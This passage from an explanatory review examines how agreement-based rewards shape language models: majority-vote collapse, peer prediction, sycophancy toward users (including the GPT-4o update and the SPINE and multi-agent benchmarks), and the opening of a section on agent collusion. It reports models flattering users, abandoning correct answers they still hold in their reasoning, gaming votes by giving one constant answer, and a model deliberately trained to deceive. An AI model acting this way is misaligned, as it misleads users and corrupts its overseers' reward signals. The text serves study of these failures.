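The change starts slowly and speeds up, because as A becomes more common, an agent that chooses A is more likely to match another agent. A developer who tracked only agreement would see steady improvement.

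Group-relative training, which *Learning to Negotiate* also used, puts further pressure on minority answers. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that as the majority grows, the advantage of agreeing with it shrinks toward zero while the penalty for dissent grows. When 9 of 16 samples agree, a majority answer has an advantage of +0.88 and a minority answer has −1.13. When 15 of 16 agree, the figures are +0.26 and −3.87. A lone dissenting answer therefore gets the heaviest penalty, even if it is the only correct one.

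A model can also reach full agreement without working on the problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem, which would win every vote.

### Why the method often works

The same process helps when the model's most likely answer is right. In the example above, if A were correct, accuracy would rise from 55% to 100%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, with two possible answers, the majority in a very large sample is right whenever the model is right more than half the time. With more options, the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

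Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each. On every question it gives one answer 55% of the time, and this more common answer is correct on 80 of the questions. Its accuracy before training is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53%. If training makes it always give its more common answer, its accuracy rises to 80%. Accuracy falls from 45% to zero on the 20 questions where that answer is wrong, but rises from 55% to 100% on the other 80.

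The results in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* agree with this account, even though the paper contains the proof of collapse. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, TTRL did about as well as training with the correct answers.

| Model | Before training | Majority reward (TTRL) | Reward for correct answers (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 47.0% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.4% |
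| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

However, Zhang and colleagues also found that performance under majority voting collapsed as training went on, which they attribute to the mechanism in their proof. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. The method is therefore least reliable on the hardest questions, which are also the ones developers are least likely to have an answer key for.

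### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The gains cannot all come from making a model more likely to give the answers it already favoured. In one TTRL experiment, the accuracy of a Qwen model's majority answers rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, which means many of these answers must have changed from wrong to right. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the effect that questions in a batch have on one another. A model uses the same parameters for every question, and each training step adds up the adjustments from all the questions in the batch. At practical batch sizes, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions accounted for the rest.

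The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on whether they push the model in a common direction. In a simplified example, 64 of 100 questions have a correct majority, and each pushes the model one unit toward better reasoning. The other 36 each push it one unit sideways. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, leaving a sideways push of about √36 = 6 units against 64 useful ones. With 10,000 questions, it is about 60 against 6,400. But if all the wrong votes push the same way, the sideways push is 36 against 64 with 100 questions and 3,600 against 6,400 with 10,000, so adding more questions doesn't help.

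Wilson and colleagues measured these adjustments in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the adjustments from majority votes pointed in the same direction as those from correct answers. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the researchers estimate that the combined update improved expected accuracy on 82% of them. When they randomly reversed up to 30% of the correct labels, the direction of the update did not change. When they instead reversed the same share by length, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the update no longer pointed in that direction.

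The researchers acknowledge limits to this explanation. Training on correct answers still produced better final results than training on majority answers. They expect majority rewards to fail on widely held misconceptions, or when training repeats the same questions until errors build up. The collapse proof applies to the second case because it models repeated training on one question.

A harmony reward that favours giving way in conversation does so on every task, so its errors are more like those from the common rule than those from random reversals. Wilson and colleagues found that rewards favouring one kind of response on every question, such as confident answers or answers that a learned reward model preferred, performed measurably worse than rewards for correctness. They did not test a reward for conceding, so its effect on an agent's training remains a guess.

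### Keeping minority answers alive

One remedy for collapse is an exploration bonus, which rewards a model for keeping several answers in play. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong it has to be. They first analysed the pairwise agreement reward together with a pull toward giving all *n* possible answers equally often. The strength of the pull, *c*, leads to one of three results:

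- Below 1/*n*, the model collapses onto one answer from almost any start.
- Above *n* / [4(*n* − 1)], the model ends up giving all answers equally often.
- Between these values, the result depends on where the model starts.

With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. Between them, a model whose leading answer has probability *M*, with the rest divided equally among the others, stays spread out only if the pull *c* is greater than *n* × *M* × (1 − *M*) / (*n* − 1). The pull must be at least 0.18 if the leading answer starts at 20%, and 0.27 if it starts at 40%. If it starts at 50% or more, the pull must exceed the upper boundary of 0.28. A pull of 0.2 would therefore keep a model that starts at 20% spread out, but could not restore the spread in one that has already collapsed.

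A leading answer's reward grows with its share of the samples, so the model can collapse onto that answer. If all 16 samples give the same wrong answer, there is no correct answer to reward, and even a perfect answer checker cannot select one.

How strong a bonus for rare answers needs to be depends on when the developer adds it. In a group of *G* samples with one dissenting answer, that answer loses the majority reward of 1 but gains log(*G* − 1) times the bonus strength. It therefore scores higher than the others if the strength is above 1 / log(*G* − 1), which is 0.51 for a group of eight. This threshold is the same for preventing collapse and for undoing it if the developer adds the bonus before dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation. If the developer adds it afterwards, both thresholds rise and are no longer equal. In groups of 64, the calculated thresholds are 0.57 to prevent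 collapse and 1.95 to undo it.

Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus on a small Qwen model with 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Each problem came up about 25 times during training. Without a bonus, the model ended up giving the same answer in at least 95% of samples on between 66% and 79% of the eligible problems. With a bonus of 0.6, added before the division, this happened on at most 2% of them.

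The bonus preserved more correct answers but did not make the model better at choosing them. At least one of 32 samples was right on 71% of problems with the bonus, compared with 56% without it. But a single sample was right 36.5% of the time with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without it and 35.4% before training. When a separate model picked the best of 32 samples, it was right 56.9% of the time with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The selecting model did best with the untrained model's samples, at 60.3%.

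A bonus that treats all answers alike cannot correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their model of a single question, such a bonus preserves the order of the answers' probabilities, so the most likely answer remains the most likely. Changing the order requires some information about which answer is right, such as a proof or a calculation that a program can check.

### Consensus in collaborative training

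Agents that exchange suggestions while working on a problem can reach agreement by adopting each other's mistakes. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, trained agents for such tasks and considered rewarding consensus, but found in preliminary experiments that this was "counterproductive" and often made the agents' conclusions less correct. They mention this in a footnote without figures, so it is a useful warning but weak evidence about the size of the effect.

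The researchers chose to reward success at the task. One task was a logic puzzle with four cards showing U, S, 8 and 9. The group had to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is U and 9, because an odd number behind the U or a vowel behind the 9 would break the rule. If a partner suggested turning over the 8, an agent rewarded for consensus could accept, even though the 8 cannot break the rule whatever is on its other side.

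In the version of the puzzle without free conversation, an agent earned 1 point for supporting a card that belonged in the solution, lost 1 for supporting a wrong one, and earned 0.5 for admitting uncertainty when it was justified. Agents earned nothing for agreement by itself.

The method, Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), also discourages agents from following suggestions uncritically. After the agent responds to a partner's suggestion, the researchers calculate how likely the same response would have been if the prompt had stated that the suggestion would not help. They then subtract a penalty for the difference:

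training score = task success − *a* × (drift from a reference model) − *b* × (difference between the two prompts)

A large *b* would teach the agent to ignore its partner, but the reward for task success gives it a reason to use good suggestions. Of the values the researchers compared, 0.2 worked best. At 0.01 the agent was too easily misled, and at 1 it was too rigid.

Nath and Krishnaswamy tested the agents, based on Llama 3-8B, in 100 conversations per task with GPT-4o as the partner. On the card puzzle, ICR agents had an accuracy score of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the second task, the agents had to work out the weights of coloured blocks, and their score combined the number of shared statements about the blocks with the correctness of those statements. ICR agents scored 14.06, compared with 7.37 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

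Shared understanding therefore grew without any reward for it, although the block task is better evidence of this than the card puzzle. In the card puzzle, "common ground" meant the number of new kinds of solution that came up during the conversation, so ICR's score of 3.35, against 2.94 for ordinary reinforcement learning, shows a wider discussion rather than closer agreement. When the researchers counted shared statements in the block task without adjusting for correctness, ICR agents still built up more common ground than the others, especially about the order of the blocks by weight. The main comparison did not include an agent trained on consensus, so it cannot show how much worse that reward would have been.

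### Negotiation training as a counter-case

*Learning to Negotiate* provides the best evidence for including agreement in a reward. In a judge model's comparisons, its negotiation-trained model resolved conflicts better than the untrained model. The negotiation-trained model also won 73% of direct comparisons with a model trained on the same values without negotiation. Anantaprayoon and colleagues found little change in general ability. Accuracy went from 85.5% to 85.9% on a test of following instructions, and from 28.6% to 26.6% on difficult science questions. Scores on two mathematics competitions rose by about two points each, but each competition had only 30 questions, so these gains could easily be due to chance.

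A deadlock gets a reward of zero. Otherwise, the reward depends on the quality of the written solution. The judge model rates how far the solution expands what the researchers call knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. But any agreement that scores at least 1 gets a higher reward than a deadlock, so the agent does better with a poor compromise than with an honest failure to agree.

To guard against hollow agreement, the researchers instructed the model that checks for agreement to reject vague principles, a plan that one agent simply orders the other to follow, and unwilling surrender, such as "fine, whatever". But this check reads only the most recent exchange and can catch only reluctance that shows in the text, so an agent that drops a serious objection and cheerfully accepts would pass. To save memory, the agents also see only the last two turns when they respond, so an objection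 from the first turn can disappear from view before anyone has answered it.

In one published example, a therapist learns that a client committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent prioritizes confidentiality and the other prioritizes justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed guiding the client toward a voluntary confession, and a judge model preferred this to the untrained model's plan for an anonymous confession. The trained model's plan may well be better, but it resolves the conflict only if the client agrees to confess.

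The experiment measured agreement rates, rounds of negotiation and judges' preferences, none of which would reveal an objection that an agent suppressed. It also did not separate the effect of scoring deadlock as zero from the effects of the dilemmas, the opposing roles or the quality score. Solutions improved under a reward that included agreement, but the experiment does not establish that rewarding agreement caused the improvement.

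The scoring is also uncertain. A stronger model rescored 100 dialogues using the same instructions. Its score exactly matched the training judge's in only 28 cases, and the correlation was weak (0.24). The two models' average scores did rise together, so the training judge gave some useful direction.

### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Peer prediction tries to reward agreement only when it carries information. Researchers developed it to get honest answers from groups of people when nobody can check the answers, for example when paying online workers to label images. One version looks at several questions at once:

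score = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

If two reporters always answer "yes", they agree on every question, but one reporter's answer to the first question also always matches the other's answer to the second. Subtracting the second rate of agreement from the first gives a score of 1 − 1 = 0. This scoring removes the reward for answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

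Suppose the true answer is "yes" half the time and two reporters are each right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. On the same question, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Their answers to different questions match 50% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If both improve to 90% accuracy, the score rises to 0.32, so it rewards them for becoming more accurate.

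Rewarding agents for agreement works only if their mistakes are independent. Two copies of one model often make the same mistake, and they get the same score for that as they would for both being right.

| Two reporters | Agreement, same question | Agreement, different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answer at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% accurate, independent mistakes | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
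| 90% accurate, independent mistakes | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| 80% accurate, identical mistakes | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Always wrong | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Answer "yes" if the question has an even number of words | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The last row assumes that half the questions have an even number of words. The reporters in that row learn nothing about the answers, yet they earn more than two independent reporters who are right 90% of the time. Copies of a model could arrive at such a rule without communicating, because they see the same question and process it in the same way.

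The repair therefore stops a model from giving the same answer to every question, but not from settling on a wrong answer to each one. In the earlier example, two samples for the same question agreed 50.5% of the time before training and always agreed afterward. If the wrong answers vary enough to keep agreement across questions at 50%, the score rises from 0.005 to 0.50 as accuracy falls to zero.

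### Peer prediction with language models

A recent use of the idea with language models replaces exact matches with a measure of how well one answer predicts another. In the method of Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, several models answer a question. A separate model, called the expert, then estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's:

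score = log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading)

If reading the first answer raises the expert's probability for the second from 20% to 50%, the first participant earns log(2.5), or about 0.92. If the probability doesn't change, the participant earns nothing. A participant earns little for an answer the expert could already predict.

Qiu and colleagues used these scores to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been deliberately trained to be deceptive. They trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. It worked better than training on ratings from a judge model of the same size as the expert, or from one with 7 billion parameters. Judge models did worse than random guessing when they evaluated deceptive models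 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

The method also has a mathematical guarantee. If all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to change strategy. No other equilibrium gives participants a higher expected reward. Qiu and colleagues show that when prior beliefs differ, the guarantee still holds approximately if the pool of participants and experts is large and varied.

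However, the guarantee concerns honesty rather than accuracy. It assumes that each participant has a private answer and either reports or distorts it, so it does not cover agents that coordinate on some other feature of the question. Participants that honestly report a shared misconception can also help the expert predict one another's reports very well. The recovery from deliberately deceptive training is encouraging, but correcting a mistake that every copy of a model learned in the same way is a different problem.

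## Sycophancy towards human users

Sycophancy towards users reduces accuracy or harms the users' own interests. Its main suspected source is the use of people's approval as a reward. This is the most common harmony reward, and developers use it because most requests have no answer key.

Suppose users who state a belief are wrong 30% of the time. They approve of 80% of answers that agree with them, whether or not they are right, and 50% of answers that correctly contradict them. A model that agrees with users when they are right and corrects them when they are wrong has an average approval rate of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. A model that always agrees has a rate of 0.80, so training on approval favours it even though it endorses every user error. This happens even though users approve of half of the correct contradictions. If users were wrong only 5% of the time, constant agreement would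 still get slightly more approval (0.80 compared with 0.785).

### From ratings to a reward

Having a person rate every training attempt would be slow and expensive, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores matches how often raters prefer one to the other:

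probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time, the agreeing answer's score has to be about 0.41 higher. In the idealised version of training that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses, this gap multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41 × β), where β measures how strongly training favours higher-scoring answers. A model that endorsed a certain mistake 20% of the time before this training would endorse it 27% of the time if β is 1, 65% if β is 5 and 94% if β is 10. A modest preference among raters can therefore lead to nearly constant agreement. The increase is much smaller if the model hardly ever endorsed the mistake before training. At a β of 5, a rate of 0.1% would rise to less than 1%.

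A reward model can score corrections higher than agreement on average even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters favour agreement by 60% to 40% in nine comparisons out of ten but reject it 99% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the agreeing answer endorses a dangerous dose of a drug. The average log odds of preferring agreement are then about 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

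To test whether real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge to the correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the one with the highest score made the result more sycophantic on those prompts and more truthful on the rest. Training on these scores would therefore still teach a model to endorse a large minority of users' mistakes, even though corrections scored higher on most prompts.

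According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Some raters may find agreement kinder, while others may share the user's misconception and mark the correction as wrong. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. The paper offers this as a conjecture and does not test it. Users rate answers to their own prompts whenever they click the thumbs-up button in a chat window.

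### Yes men

Economists have studied the same problem in employees. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Prendergast considers firms that have no objective measure of a worker's performance and rely on a supervisor's judgement. To motivate the worker, the firm links pay to that judgement, which gives the worker a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion.

For example, a firm asks an engineer to estimate the cost of a repair. It can't check the answer, so it pays the engineer more the closer the estimate is to the manager's own. The engineer's research points to $120,000, but they have heard that the manager expects about $100,000. If the research and the rumour are equally good guides to what the manager thinks, the best prediction of the manager's figure is $110,000, so the engineer reports that. The firm has paid for research and received a number that partly repeats the manager's opinion.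 A fixed salary would remove the reason to distort the report, but also the reason to do the research. Prendergast shows that a firm may still be better off without incentive pay, because honest reports can be worth more than the extra effort. The pressure to conform also makes firms likely to centralise their decisions.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, respond by showing that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can give the worker reason both to work hard and to report truthfully.

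The firm can write such a contract for the engineer. It asks for two figures, the engineer's own estimate and what the engineer has heard about the manager's. It then calculates the $110,000 prediction itself and pays the engineer more the closer that prediction is to the manager's figure. Reporting $110,000 as the research result would now lower the calculated prediction to $105,000 and reduce the engineer's expected pay. More careful research improves the prediction, so the engineer can still expect to earn more by doing it.

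This contract has demanding requirements. The firm has to know how reliable the research and the rumour are, and the manager has to settle on a figure before seeing the report. Most importantly, the engineer must not know the manager's opinion exactly. If the engineer did, research would not improve the prediction, so the contract would no longer reward doing research.

If a user writes "I think the answer is London" and then rates the model's answer, the model can match the user's opinion without working out the answer itself. An independent rater whose view does not appear in the prompt would come closer to meeting the contract's requirements, but may still reward a supportive tone or share the user's mistake.

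### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product is a spring 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, whose release finished on April 25, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On the night of April 27 OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

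OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

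OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, and its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive results from users. The trial could not have caught the problem, because it measured user approval, which the new signal also rewarded. A company that picks whichever version users like best is also selecting for agreement, even if it never trains on their ratings.

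OpenAI did not report how the model behaved with the other changes but without the thumbs-up signal, so the case does not show how much that signal contributed. The case is strong evidence that a large developer can release a sycophantic model even when nearly all of its measurements look favourable. OpenAI later said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release.

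### Training for warmth

A developer may want a model to be friendly without agreeing with everything. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to be friendly also makes it sycophantic. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style and told it to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses.

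The warm models' error rates on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than those of the originals. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but its main analysis supports the lower average.) The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief. It was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, but only 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

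Apart from Llama-8b, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply damaged them, and a developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points.

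None of this training used people's approval as a reward. The models learned by imitation, so the experiment shows that training a model to be warm can also make it agree with people when they are wrong, even if agreement isn't rewarded. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften hard truths in writing, so a model that learns to sound kind may also learn to concede. Instructing models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. The tested models are now old, and commercial developers use more elaborate training, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. The researchers propose training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, but they did not test this.

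### Effects on quarrels

A wrong answer about medicine harms the user who believes it, but agreeing with a user about a quarrel can also harm the other person involved, who has no chance to tell the model their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models take the user's side and how this affects people.

In response to general requests for advice, 11 models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than human respondents did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time.

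The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model that either supported or criticised what they had done. The table shows how the supportive version compared with the critical one.

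| | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Of the participants who had received support, 50% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Participants still rated the supportive answers 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the model for similar questions. A model trained on these ratings would learn to take the user's side.

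The experiments had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took attempts at a neutral response as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference came from support making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them conciliatory. They also measured what people intended to do or wrote straight after the conversation, not whether they made up with anyone.

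### Effects on other decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who received no AI advice, and found more reassuring results. They asked 1,500 participants to make decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to update an estimate after new evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI model before making their final choice, while others made it without AI.

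The model was sycophantic by the study's measure, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. People who leaned opposite ways still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82.3% of 249 surveyed researchers had predicted the opposite. If the sycophancy had pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, they should have ended up further apart. Advice also made answers more accurate on tasks with a right answer.

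Sycophantic advice can still contain useful information. A person leaning towards a risky investment may hear three arguments for it and two against, and one of the arguments against may be new to them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. This has limits. When they instructed the model to be more sycophantic, people's choices converged less, although they still moved no further apart than those of people without advice.

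The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Cheng and colleagues compared support with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared advice with no advice. The tasks also differed, because someone deciding how to invest gives the model the same information that anyone else would have, while someone describing a quarrel gives it only one side. Both studies found that greater sycophancy moved people towards their original position.

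The two studies also seem to differ on what users want. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred support to criticism, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like a moderate amount of agreement and dislike more. If so, user approval would push a blunt model towards flattery and an extremely flattering one back towards honesty. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found no rise in sycophancy over time, which counts against the idea that competition for users is steadily making models more sycophantic.

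### Long conversations with 2026 models

The results for those 102 models cover only their first responses. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei et al., 2026) measured how well newer models hold a correct position when a user keeps arguing. Each conversation begins with a question that contains a false assumption or a stereotype. A second language model plays a user who sincerely believes the claim, never gives way and makes a new argument in every message, for up to 25 turns. A model "collapses" if it asserts the false claim in its own voice, without conditions. Soft concessions do not count. The table includes the few answers that were already wrong on the first turn, and the second column shows these separately.

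| Model | False facts: wrong on the first turn | False facts: collapsed by turn 5 | False facts: collapsed by turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

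GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed a stereotype in a fifth of the longer conversations but never within the first five turns, so a five-turn test would have missed it. Emotional appeals were the most effective kind of pressure and weakened the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them.

Lack of knowledge does not explain most of these failures. Among models whose written reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the failures they analysed. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and held to this for several turns. On turn 12, its reasoning called agreement a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply agreed with the user without the correction.

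Tang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses to please the user. The model's reasoning shows that the right answer was available, but not that approval training caused the concession. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that models without such training can also yield to wrong answers from other models. The SPINE researchers tested an Olmo model before and after its later training. On stereotypes, the earlier version collapsed in 8% of conversations and the later one in 44%. However, the earlier version often gave repetitive replies that did not engage with the user, so the researchers warn against comparing the two versions.

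Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, and the simulated user adapted its arguments to the model's replies, which produced many more collapses than a fixed script did. The figures are therefore best read as a measure of how models behave under unusual pressure, not of how often they mislead ordinary users. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every conversation, including its own, and agreed with a human annotator on 88% of 100 sampled turns.

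### Sycophancy in a team of agents

When several agents answer one user, each can defer to the user and encourage the others to do the same. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar et al., 2026) studied this with six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A simulated user stated a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Each agent first judged independently whether the user was correct, then saw the others' verdicts and could change its own over several rounds. This differs from yielding to other agents in a debate because the agents know what the user wants to hear.

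The researchers also asked each model the same questions without mentioning the user's view, and treated those answers as its private belief. They used three measures:

- The agreement rate is the share of all questions on which the model says the user is correct.
- Stance-change sycophancy is the same share among only the questions on which the model privately disagrees with the user.
- Confident sycophancy also covers only those questions, but averages the probability the model gives to agreeing.

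Suppose a model privately shares the user's mistake on 10 of 100 questions and agrees with the user each time. It privately disagrees on the other 90 but endorses the user's answer on 18 of them. Its agreement rate is 28%, and its stance-change sycophancy is 18 / 90 = 20%. The agreement rate is higher because it includes the mistakes the model shared out of ignorance, as well as the cases in which it abandoned its own answer. If the model gives a 40% probability to agreeing on a question but then disagrees, that question adds 0.4 to the confident sycophancy total and nothing to the stance-change total.

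Without any intervention, the agents' accuracy fell as they talked. Kasprova and colleagues then gave each agent a list that labelled its peers from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", based on how each had behaved alone on a separate set of questions. The accuracy of the majority's final verdict rose by 10.5 percentage points, and by 14 points on 15 subjects that were not used to work out the labels. The smallest Llama model gained the most, at 22 points. The researchers also report that sycophancy across the group after the discussion fell by 8.8%.

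This intervention needs only a few lines of text and no retraining. But the user in these experiments is always wrong, so an agent is accurate whenever it says "incorrect". A team that contradicted every user without reading the question would score 100%, but it would score only 50%, no better than guessing, if half the users were right.

The added text may also have made the agents more suspicious of the user. It said that a less sycophantic agent had been more reliable "at resisting an incorrect user stance", which implies that this user might be wrong too. Kasprova and colleagues also tested randomly assigned labels, which generally reduced sycophancy less than the real ones. This suggests the information about each peer helped, but it doesn't show that the agents would still have supported a user who was right.

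### Tact and needless contradiction

Sycophancy means giving up a view to please the user, so an agent can express its view tactfully without being sycophantic. An agent that answers "I can see why that email hurt, but sending this reply will probably cost you the client" sympathises with the user and still warns against sending the reply. SPINE makes a similar distinction in its scoring. A reply can earn 3 out of 4 for holding the correct position without a substantive concession, even if it does not explicitly reject the user's claim. It scores 2 if it makes a soft or conditional concession, and 1 if it mostly validates the user and buries the correction.

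One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments varied the tone and content of replies separately. How far people thought they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether a reply supported or criticized their actions, while a warm or neutral tone made no significant difference. Making a sycophantic model sound less friendly would therefore probably not help its users. A developer can keep a friendly tone, provided that the training does not also change the content, as it did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

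Changing one's mind is not always sycophantic. A good agent should concede when a user supplies a fact it lacked or catches a real mistake. The simulated users in SPINE and *Too Polite to Disagree* never do either, so a stubborn agent would do very well on both tests.

Training can produce needless contradiction as easily as flattery. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that contradicting a user who is right wins approval 20% of the time. A developer can detect agreement but not whether the user is right, so they subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every answer that agrees.

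| Penalty for agreeing | What earns more when the user is right | What earns more when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Agreeing | Agreeing |
| Between 0.3 and 0.6 | Agreeing | Contradicting |
| Above 0.6 | Contradicting | Contradicting |

Only the middle range produces an honest model, and the developer would not know its boundaries in advance. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a penalty that applies only when the user's belief is false. In this example, that penalty would favour honesty at any size above 0.3, because it never penalises agreement with a user who is right. The paper proves that the smallest sufficient penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping it from becoming more sycophantic than it was before approval training. The penalty does not remove the sycophancy the model already had, and the researchers have not yet tested whether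 it preserves more of the benefits of approval training than cruder penalties do.

The selective penalty requires the developer to know which beliefs in the training data are false, which is possible for trivia but not for most quarrels. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model penalised for detectable agreement could learn to endorse the user through what it emphasises or leaves out. The people in Cheng and colleagues' study who took neutral answers as approval would probably still have felt the model was on their side.

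## Collusion between agents

Some conflicts protect people who take no part in them. When two shops compete for the same customers, each has a reason to keep its prices down, and the customers benefit without having to bargain. When one engineer rejects another's faulty code, the people who will use the program benefit from a disagreement they never hear about. Agents that end such a conflict may get along better and earn more, but the people it protected are worse off.

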